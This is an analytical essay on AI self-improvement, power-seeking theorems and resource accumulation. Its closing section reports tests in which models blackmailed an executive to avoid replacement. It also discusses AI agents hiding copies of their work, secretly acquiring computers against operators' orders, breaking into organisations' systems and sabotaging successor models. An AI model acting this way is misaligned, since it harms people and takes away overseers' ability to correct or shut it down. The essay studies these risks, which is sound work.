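Yudkowsky thinks the gains from self-improvement could be very large. Farming, science and computers made people far more productive, but people couldn't use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent of both. In his scenario, an AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals more computing power. It then learns to design proteins and uses them to build much faster computers. Each improvement makes the same system better at finding the next.

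He compares self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of self-improvement also depends on how long each cycle takes, as well as on how much it improves the AI. An AI that only has to edit software can go through many more cycles in the same time than one that must wait for new chip factories.

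### An economy that shares its tools

The economist Robin Hanson expected improvement to come from many firms at once. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools, and to keep its main improvements secret until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

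Hanson thought the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

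Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was *recursivity*, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not, since a computer mouse does little to make its inventor better at inventing. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AI systems would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

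Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far a winner pulls ahead. The gap grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if earlier successes make later ones easier. It shrinks if firms buy inputs from one another or can copy one another's work. Early life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival form, whereas farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson attributed the more even spread mainly to information leaking more easily.

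Gains that spread across an economy could still arrive quickly. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted in 1998 that AI would eventually make the world economy double in somewhere between a month and a year. In this scenario, no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of total progress.

### A research process with no self to improve

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives a third account, in which AI progress can accelerate without any system improving itself. AI research consists of tasks, such as writing training code and testing the results, and AI systems can take over more and more of them. If one system writes better training code for a translation program, the translation program improves but the first system doesn't change. The field can advance faster and faster as people use the improved technology in each new round of research.

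Drexler describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, including the service of developing new services. This development work can produce agents but doesn't need them to carry it out. He expects self-modifying agents to become less useful as they become easier to build, because by then the ordinary services will already be extremely capable. He also thinks people can guide and monitor the research without taking part in its fastest loop, so their involvement need not slow it down much. He doesn't consider this arrangement safe, partly because it could help malicious people or make dangerous agents easier to build.

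The three accounts compare as follows.

| | Agent | Economy | Research process |
|---|---|---|---|
| What improves | The system doing the work | Tools across many firms | The next generation of models |
| Why the work continues | It serves the system's goals | It is profitable | People fund and direct it |
| Where the gains go | They stay in one system | Firms trade and copy them | To whoever runs the research, and to others if methods leak |
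| If one company tries to stop | The system may try to continue | Rivals carry on | Work stops at that company |

The last two columns overlap, because a research process can take place inside an economy of competing firms. The agent account could become true later, if an automated research process produced such an agent.

### Bostrom's relation and a simple model

None of this settles how fast improvement would be. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a relation for thinking about it:

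rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom uses "optimisation power" here to mean design effort weighted by its quality, not the bits in Yudkowsky's formula. *Recalcitrance* is how hard a system is to improve. At first, people supply almost all the design effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it.

To see what follows, we need an assumption about how recalcitrance changes. Suppose the level of software equals all the research effort so far, raised to a power *r*:

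software level = (cumulative research effort)^*r*

Now suppose that software does the research, so that software twice as good does twice as much research per year. Doubling the software level requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before, but the software now works twice as fast:

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

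If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much effort as the last and takes 0.89 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.69 times as much effort and takes 1.35 times as long. The table shows how quickly these small differences add up when the first doubling takes one year.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings |
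|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14.5 years | 53.5 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |

In Bostrom's terms, optimisation power doubles at every step in all three rows. Recalcitrance rises by 35% per doubling in the first row, stays the same in the second and falls by 11% in the third. With *r* at 1.2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within about nine years. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the formula must fail at some point.

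Yudkowsky describes an even more pessimistic case, the "intelligence fizzle", in which returns grow only with the logarithm of effort. With base-2 logarithms, 1,000 units of work would yield an improvement of 9.97. If the AI put that improvement back into the work, the yield would rise to 9.98 and then barely increase.

The speed depends on *r*, not on whether any system wants to improve, so the same calculation would apply to Omohundro's theorem-prover, Drexler's services or Veedrac's growing script. Motives still matter because a system that wanted to improve might hide what it was doing or look for more computing power when its budget ran out.

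The model also leaves out experiments, which need computing power that better software doesn't automatically supply. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the speed of AI research is roughly labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays fixed, software that does twice as much research labour makes research only 1.46 times as fast. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling would take about 1.22 times as long as the last, and *r* would have to exceed about 1.8 for progress to accelerate. The true threshold is probably lower, since better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Companies are also adding computing capacity quickly.

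Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of one. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. In 2025, Tom Davidson and a colleague took 1.2 as their central estimate for AI software and treated anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible. Values in that range could produce either a rapid explosion or a steady slowdown, so we can't predict which to expect from past data.

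### From lines of code to research

AI companies now report how much of their own code AI writes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. By November, Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) put the share at 90%. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, though engineers still had to approve it.

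AI's share of the code written may differ from its share of the progress made. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the gain this increase implied. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. In a standard economic model, eight times as much code then makes each researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive.

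Kwa's estimate depends little on how far code can replace other research work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute, researchers who code faster soon run out of useful code to write and spend more time on ideas and analysis, which also raises their output. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so the eightfold increase comes partly from more time spent coding.

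The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Adjusting for a figure in the middle of that range, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. People also write code they wouldn't have bothered to write before. In the same trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa settled on about 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis.

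Later figures make this problem worse. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the Chinese financial news item *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (金融界, 2026). Kwa's formula would convert this to a 6.7-fold gain per researcher. But the rise from eightfold to 45-fold within a few months probably reflects how people use coding agents more than how much research they finish.

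Surveys of staff have similar weaknesses. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with the company's newest model as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) had already judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its size and wording.

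### How much faster progress has become

Measuring how fast models improve avoids the problem of counting lines of code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures this using internal data that outsiders had not seen. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In late 2025, other causes had probably mattered more than AI.

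The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it was open to several interpretations. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

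Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling overall progress would take much more than doubling research labour. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through better software and through more computing power. If only software progress speeds up, it has to go perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.
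2. Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If both matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase is larger still, perhaps ten times.

Cotra stresses that this is very uncertain, but staff at Anthropic informally reported a gain of about 12-fold. Kwa's figure is much lower, partly because it is several months older and covers only help with coding.

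The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its mind because of METR's work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

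They reached this date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in models' research judgement gives July or September 2027, while extending staff's reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they assume only that AI speeds up progress 1.7 times today. It gives a later date if they also assume a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because that implies progress has been accelerating less steeply. The methods aren't independent, since most use data from the same company over the same few months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Because the forecast then moved so far on one partly redacted report, it deserves less confidence than its precise dates suggest.

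The evidence for a speed-up is nonetheless fairly good, since code counts, staff reports and the rate of model improvement all support it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

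But a speed-up doesn't show that *r* is high enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Whatever the value of *r*, doubling the amount of research done each year roughly doubles the pace of software progress at first. If *r* is low, the pace then falls back unless AI's contribution or the supply of computing power keeps growing. If *r* is high enough, progress will keep accelerating even after AI has taken over most of the research and growth in computing power has levelled off, neither of which has happened yet.

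### Who is doing the improving

AI agents are already good at research when someone has defined what counts as success. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI. In May 2025 the best model made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 the figure was about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

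In another project, Anthropic had agents investigate whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, then scored each method by how much of that gap it closed. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

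There are early signs that AI is also getting better at deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate model, which could see how the work turned out, rated the AI's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. The comparison favours the models because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision, so the improvement between models is more informative than either figure.

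So far, the improver looks most like Drexler's research process. People set the goals and pay for the computing power, and AI does a growing share of the work. In these projects the agents improved training code or training methods, and none rewrote itself. Drexler's picture of many specialised tools fits less well, because the same general-purpose model may write code, review it and run experiments, working as an agent for hours with little supervision. The research process therefore contains agents, but there is no good evidence that their own goals keep it going.

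Competition seems a better explanation for that. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examines the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. He found that the company's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. It would slow down only if the whole industry did. Critch describes the same pressure in the production web, except that here the companies are automating their own research first.

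### Whether the gains spread

Yudkowsky's scenario implies that one system should pull steadily further ahead, and Hanson's that rivals should soon catch up. *Open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, provide a rough test because their developers rarely have access to the leaders' methods. In December 2026 the best of them were some months behind the best closed models. Several companies also compete at the frontier. So no company has done what UberTool planned, and Hanson's explanation still seems right, because researchers change jobs and publish papers, and a rival can train its model on a better model's answers.

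The lag can understate the leader's advantage, though. If a follower stays six months behind while the leader's progress doubles in speed, the gap in ability doubles too. The lag is also measured between released models, and the leading companies use stronger ones internally. A company whose best model speeds up its own research could benefit for months before its rivals had anything to copy.

Some measures suggest growing concentration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold for OpenAI, and revenue pays for computing power. But a fast-growing leader can still be replaced by a rival, as has often happened in AI. Gains have so far spread within months to companies that can afford to train large models. Most other firms rent or download a finished model,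 so they get its abilities but not the means to make the next one.

### What would separate the views

A growing lag between the leading models and open-weight models would be the best evidence that gains were staying inside one company. If the lag grew from some months to several years while open-weight developers still had plenty of computing power, that would count strongly against Hanson's account. A lag that stayed the same or shrank as AI took over more research would support it. Neither result would show whether the leading system was an agent, since a company could keep its gains secret either way.

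Developers could test whether a model acts as an agent by asking it to help train two successors, one that shares its preferences and one that doesn't. If the model worked equally hard on both, this would count against the idea that it was improving AI for its own ends. If it repeatedly did worse work on the second, or secretly passed on its own preferences, Omohundro's account would fit much better. A capable agent might recognise the test and behave well, so developers would also need to check real training runs.

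A pause could distinguish between the three accounts. Suppose one company withdrew the computing power from its automated research and told its agents to stop. If improvement ended at that company and slowed across the industry, the company's own research process would have been the main cause. If rivals soon made the same advances, competition would matter more than any one company's research. If the agents hid copies of their work or found other computers to continue on, that would be evidence for the agent account, which currently has none of this kind.

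## Resource acquisition: theorems about agents and accumulation in markets

An AI system that looked for other computers after its developers took away the ones it was using would be acquiring resources against their wishes. The agency account predicts this of capable systems with almost any goal. The optimisation account also predicts that resources will accumulate, but mainly in firms that grow faster than their rivals. Several theorems bear on the first prediction, while the second follows from the arithmetic of compound growth.

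### Why different goals call for the same resources

Steve Omohundro made the agent argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in 2012. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi can calculate more of them with more computers, and one that wants to cure a disease can run more experiments with more money. Both have a reason to acquire these resources, though neither values them for their own sake. Bostrom's list of such intermediate goals also includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better and developing better technology.

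He combines this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If so, we can't assume that a very intelligent system will care about people, but we can still guess some of what it will do. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that was told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the whole planet into computers to do so.

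### Counting end states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. They define its *power* in a given state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to one end state, and the right door leads to a hall from which the agent can reach any of three others. We don't know what the agent values, so we assign the values 10, 7, 3 and 0 to the four end states at random. The 10 is behind the right door in 18 of the 24 possible assignments, so an agent that wants the best end state goes right three times in four. Any four different numbers give the same result.

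The door on the right also gives the agent more power. If each end state's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the single end state on the left is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of the three on the right is worth 0.75 on average.

If the left door leads to shutdown, most ways of assigning values favour staying switched on, even though none of them is defined in terms of survival. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a position in the video game Pac-Man where a ghost is about to catch the player on one side and the rest of the maze lies on the other. Most sets of rewards make it best to avoid the ghost, including sets unrelated to the game's usual score.

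The theorems require the larger set of possibilities to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one, as the three end states do here. They also apply only to agents that choose perfectly in finite environments. The step from keeping options open to gathering resources is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues suspect that agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

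### Systems that don't choose the best option

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the agent need not choose perfectly, as long as the system is retargetable in roughly Flint's sense. Every setting that sends the system to the smaller set of outcomes must have rearranged versions that send it to the larger set. If the larger set contains three copies of the smaller, at least three times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller.

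The table applies several of their decision procedures to the two doors and counts how many of the 24 deals favour each door.

| How the system chooses an end state | Left more likely | Equally likely | Right more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest value | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Takes the lowest value | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Picks at random among those worth at least 5 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Draws at random twice and keeps the better | 0 | 0 | 24 |
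| Picks at random among all four | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Always takes the one on the left | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last system escapes the pattern, because changing the values can't redirect it.

The theorem also covers quantilisers, but only if their baseline makes every option equally likely. A quantiliser whose baseline is ordinary human behaviour can avoid the pattern, because it will rarely take over a data centre if people rarely do.

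This result supports the optimisation view because it doesn't require the system to have wants or a plan. The system could even be a training procedure, which takes a set of rewards from a developer and produces a trained model. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no change in the rewards could make it produce a player that explored further. A better algorithm can reach the neighbouring rooms, and if a sword there is worth more than the key in the first room, it will train a player that leaves. Turner and Tadepalli therefore speculate that as training methods improve, they will become more retargetable and more likely to produce systems that seek power.

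However, the definition is now so broad that a system choosing at random counts as seeking power. Such a system usually goes right only because most of the end states are there. If someone locked the right-hand door, it would not look for a key. Carlsmith's argument depends on systems that work against the people trying to stop them, and this theorem gives no reason to expect that from a system that doesn't plan.

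The result also depends on what a system chooses between. Suppose that at the start of Montezuma's Revenge, climbing down a ladder is the only one of five moves that doesn't kill the player. If changing the system's values changes which first move it chooses, the player will usually die, because four of the five moves are fatal. If changing them changes which final outcome it chooses, the player will usually survive, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli find the first kind of system less worrying, but also less useful.

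### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Resources would help an agent achieve most goals.
2. Many intelligent agents will therefore try to get resources.
3. They will try to get so many that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future.

The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which the first does not establish. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, the theorems show that an agent will usually want to be in a good position to achieve its goals, which would also be true of an agent trying to save the whales.

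His second objection changes the two-door example. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with nine harmless ones, in each of which the system counts sheep in a slightly different way. The left door now leads to nine end states and the right door to three, so the best one is on the left three times in four. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, designers can make most agents harmless by adding enough of these states. But a sensible agent might treat all nine as much the same, in which case counting end states is a poor guide to what it will do.

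The second possibility seems much more likely, and it weakens the theorem. The number of end states matters only if they differ in ways that training could make a system care about. The possible uses of a million computers probably differ more in these respects than the possible ways of counting sheep. But that is a judgement about training, and it can't be derived from the theorem.

Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the values it is likely to have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

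He thinks training could give an AI system similarly stable values. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that the model understood what people would want, but weak evidence of how a more capable system would act when nobody asked it such an obvious question.

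### Gallow's agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do. In a single decision between two options with different consequences, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. This holds even if one option would bring her more resources, because she may also care about how she gets them. If she wants to calculate pi, for example, she might prefer not to stop to seize more computers.

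Gallow also distinguishes the value of having something from the value of pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. An agent sent to fetch milk as quickly as possible would only slow itself down by first making itself more intelligent.

He finds that random desires do lead to three biases.

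*Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance.* Suppose one option has only one possible result, and two others each have two equally likely results. If the values Sia assigns to all five results are drawn from the same bell curve, Sia picks the first option about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%.

An agent leans towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to get the first prize. If the three possible outcomes have independent random values, there is a two-in-three chance that the best one is an outcome she can reach by keeping her desires.

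*She leans towards options that allow more choices later.* The two-door example therefore survives, because she gets to choose again in the hall.

But an agent that prefers more choices may still risk its survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Gallow shows that if she commits to a complete plan at the start, she will probably play at least once, because far more of the possible plans begin with playing.

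Gallow's criticism is strongest against people who hope to predict what AI will do without knowing anything about how developers make it. It doesn't settle what a trained system would do, because random desires are as likely to concern means as ends, while developers mostly score systems on results. A system trained this way may be indifferent to how many computers it uses, and would then favour getting more whenever they are cheap and useful. Gallow concludes that we need more evidence about whether AI systems will have desires and which ones they are likely to have.

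Other critics question particular parts of Bostrom's argument. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### When every agent prefers more

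In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the original claim. He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. With a little computing power, an agent can give any one of them a probability of 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. With a lot, it can raise that to 80%, leaving 10% for each. Any expected utility maximiser that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes will want more computing power, whichever one it prefers.

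The agent may also take risks to get more computing power. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the agent, its expected utility is 0.625 with a little computing power and 0.85 with a lot. It would therefore accept up to about a 26% chance of getting its worst outcome to get the larger amount. An agent with other goals might accept a smaller risk.

Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the other nine equally likely. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should take the first option, because the second leaves a one-in-12 chance of that outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives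 it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. We can't say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can avoid this problem.

He therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts most about an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome, because very few goals would be better served by pursuing something else. It predicts much less in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. Power also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. For example, if everyone in a group ordering a pizza would happily accept anyone's suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings.

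After these criticisms, the agent argument still works for systems that care about large outcomes in the world, have few moral limits on how they reach them, and can gain resources without giving up or risking much. The theorems don't show how often training will produce such systems. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry us, but none of these results gives a probability for systems that developers have tried to train well.

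### Reinvestment

Resources can also pile up without any of these assumptions about goals. Suppose two firms each start with $1 billion of capital and earn 20% on it every year. The first reinvests 90% of its profits, so it grows by 18% a year. The second reinvests 30% and pays the rest to its owners, so it grows by 6%.

| Year | First firm's capital | Second firm's capital | First firm's share |
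|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | 50% |
| 5 | $2.3 billion | $1.3 billion | 63% |
| 10 | $5.2 billion | $1.8 billion | 75% |
| 20 | $27.4 billion | $3.2 billion | 90% |

After 20 years, the first firm holds about 90% of the combined capital, whether its managers want to build an empire or have kept the same dividend rule for years without thinking about it. The share of the two firms' combined profits going into growth rises from 60% to 84%, although neither firm has changed its policy. Someone who saw only the combined figures might conclude that managers had become more ambitious.

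A far-sighted owner might choose the same policy deliberately. The second firm pays out seven times as much as the first at the start, but from year 19 the first firm pays out more. So we can't tell from the growth alone whether anyone planned it.

The process slows down if returns fall as a firm gets bigger. If the second firm keeps earning 20% and the first firm's return drops below about 6.7%, the first firm will grow more slowly and its share will shrink, even though it still reinvests nearly everything. Large firms often run out of good investments, which is one reason a single firm doesn't own everything.

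Machines that can make more machines could remove some of these limits. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines make copies faster than one for one, and buyers can't perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero.

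A small advantage is enough for mutants to outnumber ordinary machines if it lasts. If mutants make 11 machines for every ten they replace, while ordinary machines just replace themselves, a single mutant's descendants will outnumber a million ordinary machines after about 145 rounds, even though none of these machines wants anything. But the result depends on buyers being unable to tell the machines apart. If buyers could reliably recognise the mutants, they could refuse to pay for them, so better inspection would be one of the most useful precautions.

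### The build-up of AI computing

Computing power is the clearest current example of accumulation. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned roughly $650 billion in capital spending for the year, much of it on data centres and chips.

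Companies buy chips because they expect customers to pay for AI and fear that rivals will get ahead, so growth this fast doesn't require any AI system to want more chips. This partly fits the reinvestment example, but people at these companies deliberately planned to acquire computing power, so the build-up is better evidence about firms than about the goals of AI systems. Some companies also depend on lenders and shareholders, not just reinvested profits, to pay for their expansion.

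In autumn 2026 those investors became more cautious. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index of American shares, fell by 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the November fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction.

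Lower share prices make expansion more expensive. A company that wants to raise $10 billion by selling new shares at $200 must sell 50 million. If the price falls to $150, it must sell about 67 million, which leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Lenders may also charge higher interest. Higher financing costs can therefore slow the build-up of data centres without anyone deciding to slow AI down. This affects a company that pays for data centres from its own profits much less, so a downturn could also leave the richest firms with a larger share of the world's computing power.

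We don't yet know how much the fall has slowed construction. Epoch's estimate uses data only up to mid-2026, and companies often order chips and start buildings long before they use them.

### Where the predictions differ

Agents and markets could produce the same growth in total resources, but the details should differ.

| | AI agents with their own goals | Growth and selection among firms |
|---|---|---|
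| Who holds the resources | AI systems control money, access or computers that nobody granted them | Firms and their investors |
| What happens when returns fall | Acquisition continues if it still serves the system's goals | Acquisition slows as profits shrink and investors withdraw |
| Whether anyone hides it | Systems hide it if they expect people to object | Firms usually advertise it to investors |

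Legal ownership won't always show who controls resources. If an AI system ran a company and the company's shareholders could no longer overrule it, they would still own the data centres on paper. A better test is whether the owners could sell the data centres, or switch them off, against the system's advice. In the production web scenario, owners lose this ability even though no single system sets out to take it.

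Falling returns provide a useful test because profit and other goals can then lead to different decisions. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and will earn $25,000 over its life. A firm that keeps buying such chips will eventually run out of money or investors. An agent that wanted to prove theorems might still buy them if it had the money and nothing better to spend it on. We would need to watch for a long time to tell the difference, because firms also overbuild when they are too optimistic. An agent may also stop acquiring resources early if its goal requires few of them. For example, an agent that wants only one cup of coffee has little use for a second coffee machine.

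Concealment is probably the most informative difference, although firms may also hide plans from rivals or mislead regulators, as Volkswagen did. Markets can also produce results that look like a conspiracy when there is none. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and similar evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. An investigator looking for a secret agreement might find nothing, because the algorithms had only adjusted to one another's prices.

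A firm has much less reason to hide new computers from the managers who will use them. If an AI system secretly rented computers against its operators' orders, and kept looking for more after they closed its accounts, competition between firms would not be enough to explain its behaviour.

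## What AI systems have done in tests and incidents

Since 2025, researchers have staged situations in which an AI model could achieve its goal by harming people or disobeying them. In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing also broke into real organisations' computers. The records show fairly clearly what these systems did, but the reasons are harder to establish because the same behaviour can come from a goal, from training that rewarded a particular result, or from imitating a character. It makes sense to prefer the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions.

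### Blackmail at an invented company

For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated jobs at invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the model handled a company's email and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models also misbehaved when the company's plans conflicted with the goal in their instructions, even though nobody threatened to replace them.

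Anthropic attributed the harmful acts to "deliberate strategic reasoning" (quoted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). The models' written reasoning supports this, since it often included an assessment of blackmail as a way to avoid replacement. Anthropic also said it knew of no such case outside tests.

The simulator account needs fewer assumptions. The story contains a threat, a secret and a deadline, and most readers could guess what happens next. A model that had learned to continue stories plausibly might write the blackmail email without any lasting wish to survive. Its training text also includes many stories about machines that refuse to let people switch them off.

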